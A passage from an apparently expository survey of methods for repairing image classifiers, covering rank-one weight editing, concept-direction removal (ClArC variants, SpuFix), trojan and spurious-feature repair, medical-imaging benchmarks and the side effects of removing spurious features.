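For the snow test, the researchers edited a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, using one ImageNet picture of a police van in which they marked the road by hand and replaced it with a snow texture. They tested the edit on real Flickr photographs of seven classes in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit lowered the error rate across several classes, but fine-tuning the model on the same altered picture did not.

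An edit like this could harm classes for which snow is good evidence, such as "ski", so the researchers checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct predictions. This check is sensible, but it would miss harm to rarer concepts whose keys overlap with those for snow.

The second test used typographic attacks with the word "iPod" on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, such as a mug and a wine bottle, with the word handwritten on an attached piece of paper. They then edited the model to map the word to a blank area. One edit used a real photograph of a labelled teapot as its exemplar, and the other used an ImageNet picture of a can opener with typed text pasted on. Both edits fixed every attack they tested without substantially reducing accuracy on clean images.

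Fine-tuning worked better here than it had with snow. Training the edited layer and all the layers after it helped the model recover from most of the attacks. But the model also began to connect the word "iPod" with "teapot", the label of the training picture, and became much worse at recognising real iPods. Training the edited layer alone fixed only some of the errors.

The editing result is impressive for one example, but the test was small and used only one word. The test does not show whether the model became less vulnerable to other words, such as "pizza" or "goose", and nobody could list every word an attacker might write.

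### The synthetic study

To test the method on more faults, Santurkar and colleagues generated exemplars automatically. One network marked the pixels of a concept such as "road", "grass" or "wheel" in ordinary images, and another redrew them in a new style, such as snow, graffiti or wood. They kept concepts that mattered to at least three classes, and excluded cases where the concept was essential to the label, such as the dog in a picture of a poodle. They ran the test on VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a dataset of scenes.

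For each concept and style, the method received a few exemplars from one class, usually three or ten. The score was

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

and counted only images that the model had labelled correctly before the change of style. A repair that reduces 200 errors to 150 scores 25%, and one that raises them to 220 scores −10%.

With three exemplars, editing often reduced errors in *other* classes by more than 20 percentage points. It also worked when the test images used a different texture, such as another kind of wood. Fine-tuning corrected many errors in the class it was trained on, but typically caused more errors than it fixed in the others. Using more exemplars or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy did not solve this.

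Santurkar and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Without the rank-one restriction, the edit worked much less well on every class. They think it overfitted the few exemplars.
- Edits to later layers worked better than edits to earlier ones.
- Applying the constraint to the whole image worked better than applying it only where the concept appeared. They suggest that this helps because it also holds the rest of the image to its original values.

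The last finding makes the method easier to use, because nobody has to mark the concept's position when computing the edit. The snow and "iPod" edits didn't use that restriction either. Someone still has to make the altered picture.

### Whether fine-tuning was a fair baseline

The comparison was fair in several ways. Both methods used the same altered images and were allowed to lose at most 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. For fine-tuning, the researchers tried four combinations of learning rate and training length and checked that the best one was not at the edge of the range.

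But fine-tuning used only the altered picture and its label, while editing also used the original picture and had the objective of making the two match. All of the fine-tuning pictures came from one class, so a model can fit them by answering "police van" for any picture with snow, which would help with police vans and hurt accuracy on everything else. The "teapot" result looks like this kind of mistake. A closer baseline would fine-tune the network so that the altered picture produced the same activations as the original.

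Another obvious baseline is ordinary training on a mix of snowy and unaltered images, which might have worked well. The researchers' pipeline redraws images automatically, so it could easily have produced snowy training pictures for every class. This training would use more computation than a single edit, which took little more than a minute, but an engineer who needs a classifier that works reliably in snow would probably accept that.

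The synthetic study also used more data than the number of exemplars suggests. For each concept and style, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and training settings on 30% of the altered images, including images from other classes, and tested on the remaining 70%. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so this doesn't explain why editing did better. But someone with only three exemplars and no validation images should expect worse results than the study reports. The snow and "iPod" tests avoid most of this problem because the researchers reused the settings from the synthetic study instead of tuning them on the new photographs.

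### What edited models lose

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, ran some of the missing baselines and asked a further question: whether an edited model still copes with blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. They made 136 editing tasks from 17 concepts and 8 styles, and edited a VGG16 and a vision transformer. They then measured two changes in accuracy:

loss on the original task = accuracy of the edited model on degraded ImageNet images − accuracy of the unedited model on the same images

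loss on the edit = accuracy of the edited model on degraded test images for the edit − its accuracy on the undegraded ones

Every editing method tested made both numbers negative. The rank-one method, which the paper calls rewriting, did the least damage to the original task. At every level of degradation, it lost less accuracy than fine-tuning the same kind of layer to make the altered and original pictures match. This is a closer comparison than the one with labels.

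Brown and colleagues also tested how much of the method's success depends on treating a layer as a memory. They built a simpler version, direct low-rank editing, which adds a matrix UVᵀ to the weights and optimises both U and V, without using a concept direction or C. They concluded from the comparison that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone. The ablation by Santurkar and colleagues is consistent with this, since removing the rank restriction made their edits much worse.

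This weakens the case that the edit succeeded because of knowledge of the network's internals. Limiting the size of the update is a standard way to prevent overfitting, and an engineer could do it without any theory of keys and values. The theory still seemed to help, because the simpler edits performed worse on degraded images.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge some technical problems with these results. Their code for rewriting subtracted the average key before computing C, which the original method does not do, and they had not yet established how much this mattered. Some of the editing images were among the ImageNet images they later degraded for testing, though on average these were only about 0.2% of the set. Their exemplars covered all the classes in each test, so the study can't show whether any method transfers to new classes, which was the main strength of the original results.

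They also found a simple way to soften an edit. If W is the original matrix and W' the edited one, the user can choose any mixture

(1 − α)·W + α·W'

with α between 0 and 1. As α rises, performance on the edit improves and accuracy on ImageNet generally falls. Someone who knows how often snow will appear in use can pick the point that suits them.

The same mixing worked when they fine-tuned a single layer of a large CLIP model on new tasks, though the best layer varied by task. Later layers did worse than earlier ones at reading house numbers. For estimating distances in driving scenes, fine-tuning one late layer gave better results than fine-tuning the entire model, at the same accuracy on ImageNet.

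### Where to edit

Santurkar and colleagues found that editing later layers worked better on average, and they edited the last one in both of their real-world tests. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) revisit the question of where to edit for newer networks. They object that the exemplar method requires someone to know the new concept, where it appears in the image and which concept it should map to. They start instead from one misclassified image and its correct label.

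They first fine-tuned different groups of three neighbouring layers in a 12-layer vision transformer that had mistaken volleyballs for basketballs. Fine-tuning the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting predictions on similar images and leaving other predictions unchanged. Editing the attention blocks did more harm to predictions on unrelated images.

They then trained a second network to select which weights within those blocks to update for a given image. They trained it on ordinary pictures with a patch from another picture pasted on, and it learned to select weights whose adjustment would restore the original prediction. Ordinary gradient descent then updates the selected weights.

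The researchers tested this on 2,354 natural photographs that the transformer tended to misclassify, and on 1,952 AI-generated images of either oil paintings or objects under stage lighting. Nearly every method could correct the single image it was given, but it was harder to correct similar images without changing the predictions on a separate set of 2,071 borderline images. The learned choice of weights gave the best balance between these two aims.

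They also ran a control that many repair studies leave out, updating the same number of weights chosen at random. Random choices did much worse than learned ones when the edit touched less than 1.65% of the model's parameters, but the difference was smaller with larger edits.

In the same tests, ROME, a rank-one method designed for language models, did poorly at correcting similar images. This is weak evidence against Santurkar and colleagues' method, which uses pairs of pictures, because the experimenters did not test it. They also applied ROME only to the last MLP block, although their own search had favoured layers 8 to 10.

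### Choosing the layer by attribution

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, argue that no single layer is the best place to apply the rank-one edit for every fault. When they edited each of the eight layers of a ResNet-18 in turn, the best layer changed with the dataset and the type of fault.

Their method needs a corrupted image and a cleansed copy, for instance a photograph with a logo on it and the same photograph without the logo. They gradually blend the corrupted image into the clean one and record how the class score responds. For each activation i in a layer,

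credit_i = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × (average gradient of the score with respect to activation i along the way)

The credits in every layer add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images, so the researchers can compare layers. They combine each layer's credits with C⁻¹k\*, the direction in which a rank-one edit would move its weights, and edit the layer with the largest result. They then measure the model again and repeat the process, possibly with a different layer, until the two scores nearly match or the loss of overall accuracy reaches a set limit.

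To check their method's choice of layer, they edited every layer separately and ranked the results. The method picked the best layer in 80% of cases for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models, and in 50% for EfficientNet-B4. The best layer was always among its top five. These percentages are rough because they come from five models of each ResNet type and two EfficientNets.

If an edit takes about a minute, an engineer can try all eight layers and keep the best edit instead of using attribution to choose a layer. Attribution saves time, possibly a lot in a network with many layers, but Yang and colleagues do not show that it finds better edits than trying every layer.

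They also give a theoretical reason to expect rank-one edits to work better for this kind of repair than for new environments such as snow. If a model learned to rely on a logo, that logo was in its training data, so the logo's key is a combination of keys that C already covers. A new concept's key might not be such a combination, and the edit could then disturb other rules. But this argument has a gap, because C has an inverse only if the stored keys span the whole space, in which case every new key is a combination of them. The problem arises only in layers where some directions never occur among the stored keys.

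A more convincing advantage is that the model already gives the right answer when the logo is absent, so the edit only has to make it give the same answer when the logo is present.

### Trojans and planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on trojans. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, and blended a semi-transparent Firefox logo into a few training images with a false label. The table gives overall accuracy and the percentage of images with the logo that still produced the attacker's chosen answer:

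| Repair | Cleansed images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Edit to layers chosen by attribution | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
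| Edit to layers chosen by attribution | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

An edit using one cleansed image beat fine-tuning on twenty. Most of that gain came without choosing the layer, since editing the last layer already cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet from 87% to 3%. With one image, choosing the layer lowered that rate by another 1.4 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The choice mattered more for a second logo, where the ImageNet attack succeeded 15% of the time after an edit to the last layer and 6% after an edit to the chosen layer.

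In the next test, the researchers planted a spurious feature by putting the logo on at least half of the training images of one class. They left the labels correct, so the models learned to treat the logo as evidence for that class. They then measured how much more accurate each model was on images of that class with the logo than without it. On ImageNet the gap began at 10.4 points. Fine-tuning on 20 images left it unchanged, while editing with 20 images cut it to 2.1 points.

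However, several of the ImageNet accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each test set contained about 48 images. A 10.4-point gap would then be five images, and a 2.1-point gap would be one. The CIFAR-10 results give firmer support. Editing reduced the gap there from 5.6 points to 0.1, while fine-tuning increased it to 10.7.

The comparison also included P-ClArC, which removes a direction from the activations. It nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on clean images of the affected class fell from 94% to 17%. A gap can thus be small because both accuracies are very low, so the accuracies themselves have to be checked too.

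### Skin lesions and Waterbirds

The skin-lesion test is closer to a real fault, since the colored patches were already in the data. They appear beside benign lesions, and an EfficientNet-B4 had learned to use them. Yang and colleagues made clean copies of the images by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image. Before the repair, accuracy was 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on clean ones, a gap of 26 points. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 21 points with ten images and to 11.5 with twenty. Editing with ten images reduced it to 1.5 points and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged at 61%.

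The gap narrowed mainly because accuracy fell on the images with patches, as expected when a misleading clue is removed. The repaired model no longer gets easy answers from the patches, but it is no better at judging lesions than it was.

On Waterbirds, they edited a ResNet-34 with ten cleansed samples:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.90 | 87.70 |
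| Fine-tuning | 63.12 | 86.50 |
| Group DRO | 63.60 | 87.60 |
| Edit to the last layer | 66.84 | 87.64 |
| Edit to layers chosen by attribution | 69.18 | 87.68 |

Editing ranked first, but the group DRO result seems too low to be a fair baseline. Group DRO beat the untreated model by only 0.7 points, and other researchers report 91.4% for it on the same dataset. A different network might explain part of that 28-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The edited model is also about 17 points below Just Train Twice. The edit is not a competitive repair for Waterbirds, though it used far less data than either method and may still suit someone who has only ten cleansed images.

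The fine-tuning baseline was weak as well. In all these tests, Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer, with one fixed learning rate for each dataset, while their own method could move between layers. Fine-tuning also improved quickly as they added images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success fell from 73% with one image to 30% with ten and 13% with twenty. They did not report how many more images fine-tuning would need to catch up, so the advantage of editing is well supported for one to twenty images but unknown beyond that.

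### Other ways to choose an edit

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, try to avoid exemplar pairs altogether. They criticise earlier editing for often needing object masks and for handling images one by one. The point about masks applies only partly to Santurkar and colleagues, whose edits worked better without that restriction. Kim and Do compute a vector for each class c:

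κ_c = (average representation of class c after fine-tuning) − (average representation of class c before it)

A user can add or subtract these vectors, either as the model runs or permanently in its weights, to change how it treats all the pictures of a class. The rank-one edit applies a correction to all the classes that share a concept, which is more useful when a fault, such as one caused by snow, affects many kinds of vehicle.

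AI agents can now write such edits. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), an agent receives a classifier that often confuses one class with another, and a few labelled examples. It must correct the confusion by changing the weights, while altering as few other predictions as possible. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ropinski and Kranz of agents that edit classifiers on request. The agents nearly always made rank-one changes to the final layer, and the edited networks were three to four points less accurate than the unedited ones. Santurkar and colleagues had allowed a loss of only a quarter of a point.

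Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such agents did not compare them with a method that uses no agent. They ran that comparison on a different kind of fault, in which someone breaks a working model while moving it to a new system, for example by reversing the colour channels or flipping a layer's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights and activations but could not use gradients, and in most rounds it did not know whether the model was faulty. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, where a repair meant recovering at least 80% of the lost score, and left all 21 sound models alone.

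The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Fine-tuning often lowered the model's score. A script that the researchers wrote once they knew the kinds of fault did almost as well as the agent on segmentation and detection models, repairing 30 of 48 against the agent's 33. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script only four. All of these faults had an exact or nearly exact inverse, so a correct diagnosis almost determined the repair. By contrast, a learned rule such as "grass suggests cow" has no earlier, correct version to restore.

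## Removing a spurious feature's direction from a trained classifier

A repair can change the activations as an image passes through the network instead of rewriting a rule in the weights. If one direction in a layer represents ink markings on skin, or a watermark, the repair resets every image's position along that direction to the typical value for clean images, so later layers receive little or no sign of the marking. This needs no retraining, but it depends on finding a direction that represents only the marking.

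### Estimating the direction

The user collects some images with the marking and some without, runs them through the network up to a chosen layer, and records the activations. A linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, then learns to tell the two sets apart:

predict "marked" if v·h + c > 0

Here h is the list of activations for one image, v is a list of weights and c is a constant. The weights v give the direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The larger v·h is, the more strongly the image shows the concept. TCAV, which the user studies tested, uses the same kind of vector.

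A direction usually identifies a concept better than any single neuron does. Pahde and colleagues used directions and single neurons to rank skin-lesion images by how strongly each indicated an adhesive bandage. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if every bandage image comes first. In one layer of a VGG16, the direction scored 1.00 and the best neuron 0.31. In some cases a neuron did better. For pacemakers in the last block of a ResNet50, the best neuron scored 0.95 and the direction 0.77.

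These rankings also help correct the labels. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled as free of rulers or pacemakers turned out to contain them. An annotator can check the top of the ranking, fix the labels and refit the direction.

However, the best direction for *detecting* a marking may be the wrong one to remove. Suppose one activation equals the image's brightness, plus 1 if the marking is present, and a second equals the brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel out the brightness, so its direction is (1,−1). But the marking changes only the first activation, so its own direction is (1,0). For repairs, Pahde and colleagues recommend a "Pattern-CAV" instead:

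v = covariance of h and t / variance of t

where t is 1 for marked images and 0 for the others. With yes-or-no labels, this is simply the average activations of the marked images minus those of the unmarked ones. The formula removes the distortion in the example, but anything else that differs on average between the two sets still ends up in v.

### The projection

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) introduced a repair called P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. In this literature, an artifact is a mark or object that tends to appear with a label for reasons unrelated to the task.

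Scale v to length one, and let z be the average activations of clean images. The repaired activations h' have to meet two conditions. Their position along v must match that of z, so v·h' = v·z. Everything at right angles to v must stay as it was, so h' = h − a·v for some number a. Putting the second condition into the first gives v·h − a = v·z, because v·v = 1. So a = v·(h − z), and

h' = h − v vᵀ(h − z)

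For example, take the direction v = (0,1), the activations h = (3,5) and the clean average z = (1,1). The difference h − z is (2,4), and its component along v is 4. Subtracting 4·v from h gives (3,1). The first activation stays at 3, although its clean average is 1, because the first component of v is 0.

Clean images at (3,1.1) and (3,4) also move to (3,1). The first hardly changes, but the second loses the information represented by the 4. Anders and colleagues explicitly assume that clean images all have nearly the same position along v, and that every other concept is encoded at right angles to v.

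If the next step in the network is a multiplication by a weight matrix W, the user can make the repair permanent by replacing W with

W' = W − (Wv)vᵀ

and adding the constant Wv(vᵀz). This is a rank-one change, like the edits that Santurkar and colleagues made. Their method chooses a new output for the concept, whereas P-ClArC makes the layer ignore the direction altogether.

### Retraining, penalties and conditional repairs

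P-ClArC gives the network no chance to learn better evidence to replace what was removed. A-ClArC, the augmentative version from the same paper, allows this by fine-tuning the model. It first adds the artifact to randomly chosen training images of every class, so that the artifact no longer predicts any class. The user can paste the artifact into the images or shift the activations along v. If the user shifts the activations, the layers up to that point stay frozen, because otherwise v might stop representing the artifact during training.

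RR-ClArC (the RR is for "right reason") fine-tunes on the original images with a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ · (v · gradient of the score with respect to h)²

The term in brackets measures how fast the class score changes as the activations move along v. Training pushes this term towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty has no effect if λ is too small, and also suppresses useful features if λ is too large.

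Reactive correction applies the projection only under some condition, such as when v·h indicates that the image contains the artifact. If the condition detects the artifact accurately, most clean images pass through unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues proposed this method in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) after finding that P-ClArC harmed predictions on clean images. The repair cycle in *Reveal to Revise* can use any of these methods once someone has identified the artifact.

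### First tests on photographs, skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues tried A-ClArC on a VGG-16 with artifacts they had found in ImageNet by clustering heatmaps. They compared it with a good baseline, the same fine-tuning without the added artifact, and tested both models by pasting each artifact into every test image. A-ClArC did clearly better on Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and on a jigsaw pattern, and slightly better on mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. It did little or no better on a watermark on garbage trucks, but that watermark did little harm to either model. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly drop.

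The evidence for P-ClArC is harder to interpret. In most of the tests, the researchers added v to the activations to imitate the artifact, then applied the projection. For skin lesions, adding the bandage direction in a late layer cut the model's average confidence in the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and the projection restored it to 0.96. But the projection resets the position along v, so it will undo an addition along v almost by construction, whatever v represents. Anders and colleagues recognised this and used heatmaps to check what each direction responded to. The heatmaps for the bandage direction marked the bandages in the late layer but were diffuse in an earlier one. The experiment does not measure how often the repaired model would recognise a cancer beside a real bandage.

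A test on coloured digits avoided the circularity, because the researchers coloured the digits in the images themselves. P-ClArC made the model more accurate on these images, while removing a random direction made it much less accurate. This control shows that the gain came from the particular direction that P-ClArC removed.

The choice of layer mattered in all of these experiments. Simple artifacts that stay in one place, such as a grey border, were easiest to isolate in early layers, while objects that vary in shape and position, such as mannequin heads, were easiest to isolate in late layers.

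A spurious feature's direction can also include concepts correlated with that feature. In one case, some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, and all of these showed the same woman in the same blue stole. Removing the "rounded corners" direction in a late layer mainly reduced the model's use of the stole, the object it was supposed to recognise.

The second case was a classifier that labelled faces as male or female and treated shirt collars as evidence for "male". Women with collars were rare in the data, so the researchers estimated the direction from pictures of men only. The resulting direction captured uncovered ears as well as collars. On women's faces, the repair mostly changed how the model used the eyes and hairline. It did not reliably reduce the collar's influence and sometimes increased it. The repair also lowered overall accuracy. The share of wrong answers it corrected was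 larger than the share of correct answers it made wrong, but the model had been 94% accurate, so more answers became wrong than became right. The people a repair is meant to help may be too rare in the data for researchers to estimate the direction properly.

### Cancelling one class's spurious evidence

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for directions without starting from labelled examples of an artifact. For each ImageNet class k, they took the terms w_kj·φ_j(x) that add up to the class score and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these lists of terms vary most among the training images of the class. If some hummingbird pictures contain a feeder and others don't, one component may capture the difference. The score then becomes

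score_k(x) = constant + α_1(x) + α_2(x) + …

where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l for image x.

The search for spurious components used an adversarially trained ResNet50. For each class, feature visualizations were generated from a plain grey image for the 128 components with the largest variance. The ten components whose visualizations gave the highest confidence in the class were kept. A person then looked at each component's visualization, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps, and marked the component as spurious only if all of them pointed to something other than the class object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person then checked the marked components.

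With its stricter criteria, this search found fewer spurious features than the neuron-based search that Singla and Feizi began and that later covered all 1,000 classes. But on the model used in the neuron-based search, the principal components captured the feeder in "hummingbird" images, while the five most important neurons for that class did not. The most important neurons for a class often respond to similar pictures, whereas principal components are at right angles to each other and so tend to pick out different ones.

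The repair, SpuFix, subtracts the spurious components whenever they help the class:

new score_k(x) = score_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components of class k. If a picture scores 12 for "hummingbird" and the feeder component contributes 4, the new score is 8. If the component contributes −1, the score stays at 12. Because the change affects only one class's score, other classes can still use the feeder as evidence, which limits the side effects.

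SpuFix also transfers to other networks without new labels. For each spurious component, the researchers find the direction in the second network that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training images, then subtract that direction's positive contributions in the same way.

To measure the effect, the researchers collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature but not the class object. For each feature, they calculated the chance that a picture of the class object gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph of the feature alone. For example, a hummingbird picture should get a higher "hummingbird" probability than a picture of a feeder without a bird. The spurious score is the average of these chances over the 100 features, and a perfect score is 1.

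| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

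The repair barely reduces accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that even the 0.6-point loss on the ResNet50 is partly a good sign, because some test images labeled "puck" or "balance beam" have the object cropped out, and the model had been classifying them correctly from the surroundings.

The large gain on the ResNet50 probably overstates how well SpuFix works. The researchers chose the test photographs from those with the highest α in that model, and α is what SpuFix subtracts. Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes ResNets rely more on backgrounds, so this adversarially trained model may have had more to repair than most. On ordinary networks, the kind people use in practice, the gains were 0.025 or less.

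Extra training data helped much more than SpuFix. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset in which some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, have their own classes, raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. But pretraining takes far more resources than 13 hours of labelling, and SpuFix still improved the pretrained model slightly.

### Medical images

Pahde and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of these repairs. They used 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs). The images contain real artifacts: bandages, rulers and ink on the skin, insertion tubes in the gut, and pacemakers on the X-rays. The researchers used interpretability tools to find and locate these, but tested the repairs on artifacts they had planted:

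- a black circle, as if seen through a microscope, on 20% of the melanoma images
- a timestamp on 10% of the digestive-tract images that showed disease
- extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart
- a burst of constant signal in half of the ECGs from patients with one heart condition

They then measured accuracy on a clean test set and on a copy with the artifact in every image. The baselines were plain fine-tuning and RRR ("right for the right reasons"), a pixel penalty of the kind described earlier, here with exact masks instead of masks computed from the network. It can't handle the X-rays, because extra brightness has no location. For a ResNet50, the results were as follows, with accuracy on clean images first and on images with the artifact second:

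| Repair | Skin lesions | Digestive tract | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| RRR with exact masks | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

RR-ClArC did best, and it needs only a yes-or-no label for each image instead of a mask. P-ClArC removed much of the fault but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 14 points. The reactive version recovered nearly all of that loss and worked just as well on images with the artifact. This is good evidence that P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by changing images without the artifact.

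The ranking of the methods depended on the network. On a VGG16, P-ClArC cut clean accuracy on skin lesions from 85% to 42%, a drop as severe as the one Yang and colleagues saw on one CIFAR-10 class. The reactive version kept it at 84%. On lesions with the artifact, RRR beat RR-ClArC, 73% to 64%. RRR did just as well with masks computed from the concept direction as with exact masks, so in that case interpretability saved the work of drawing masks but did not improve the result. On the ResNet50, the computed masks gave lower accuracy than the exact ones, 43% against 51%.

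The vision transformer results are the weakest. With the artifact present, RR-ClArC reached 31% on skin lesions, 42% on the digestive tract and 31% on X-rays, compared with 27%, 42% and 25% for plain fine-tuning. RRR reached 59% and 54% on the two datasets where it could be used. After RR-ClArC, the model's measured sensitivity along v had dropped to zero on all three datasets, so the network must still have been using the artifact through something that v did not capture. A repair can look complete by a measure based on the estimated direction while most of the fault remains, so tests need images that contain the artifact.

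The ECG model started with a smaller fault. With the artifact present, it wrongly diagnosed the affected condition in 43% of the recordings from other patients. P-ClArC reduced this to 2%, RR-ClArC to 9% and RRR to 32%, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%.

These baselines leave out an obvious competitor, a model trained with the artifact spread evenly over all the classes. The researchers could have trained one, since they could add each artifact to any image automatically. They also didn't include a method such as group DRO, which could have used the same yes-or-no labels. The experiments show that RR-ClArC can beat a pixel penalty on convolutional networks, but they don't show that this result requires a concept direction.

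### When removing the right feature still does harm

Better directions and reactive correction address the damage a repair does to *other* features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that a model can get worse even if the spurious feature is removed perfectly and the remaining features contain all the information needed.

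Their simplest case has two real features, z_1 and z_2, and a target y = 2z_1 + 2z_2. The spurious feature is s = z_1 + αz_2 for a fixed number α. The only training example has z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and they assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z_1 and 0 on z_2. With s, it can put 1 on z_1 and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

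z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + αz_2) = 2z_1 + αz_2

so it has in effect given z_2 a weight of α, although z_2 was zero in the training data. The true weight is 2. If α is 1.5, using s brings the model closer to the truth, and removing s increases its error. If α is −2, removing s helps. With more features, s can be a good guide to some and a bad guide to others, so removing it hurts the groups of people or images that vary in the first kind and helps those that vary in the second. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the dataset, so that s and y are unrelated in it, does not guarantee that removal will help.

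They found the same pattern in neural networks. In one test, a network had to decide from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. The network had 1,000 labelled photographs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
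|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the feature raised accuracy for the worst group by 26 points, but lowered average accuracy by one point and accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings by 11 points. Accuracy fell in the groups for which earrings had predicted the correct label, though it stayed far above the worst group's original accuracy.

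The losses are harder to accept in the test on toxic comments. Removing words for identity groups raised accuracy on non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" by 19 points, but lowered it on toxic ones by 40. A site using this filter would wrongly block fewer harmless comments but miss many more abusive ones. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because a few comments are toxic only when they refer to a particular group.

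Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's dependence on another. In a linear example with two such features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the lipstick task, a model that could use both hair colour and earrings scored 37.0% on people with earrings only, and 33.3% when it could not use hair colour. This supports *Reveal to Revise*'s recommendation to repeat the search for faults after each repair. Because the effect comes from training, it matters more for A-ClArC and RR-ClArC than for P-ClArC, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

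Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training. The original model, which still uses the spurious feature, labels a large set of unlabelled images. A new model without access to the feature then learns from both these labels and the true ones. In the lipstick task, self-training with 50,000 unlabelled photographs recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for the worst group. More labelled data also helps. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

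## Removing heads, singular vectors and sparse features linked to a bias

Most repairs that remove a direction begin with labelled examples of the spurious feature, and these can be scarce, as pictures of women with collars were. Researchers can instead start from the model by splitting it into many components, describing each one, and deleting those whose descriptions are irrelevant to the task. For Waterbirds, this means deleting the components that respond to places.

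### CLIP's image vector as a sum of heads

CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its blocks and heads, and Gandelsman and colleagues write the contribution of one head as

c = a_0·P·W·z_0 + a_1·P·W·z_1 + … + a_N·P·W·z_N

Here z_i is the head's input vector for token i, and a_i is the attention weight the class token gives token i. W is the head's matrix, and P maps the result into the space CLIP uses for both images and text. Because c lies in that space, a researcher can compare it with any caption's vector.

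Their algorithm, TextSpan, uses this to describe each head. It starts with the head's outputs for many images and 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. It measures how much each description's similarity to the output varies from image to image, and the description with the largest variance becomes the head's first label. TextSpan then subtracts that label's direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions and repeats the process, so that each new label captures something the earlier ones didn't.

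The researchers applied this to the 64 heads in the last four layers of CLIP ViT-L. To check the labels, they kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express and replaced everything else in the sum with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Random directions did worse than the descriptions.

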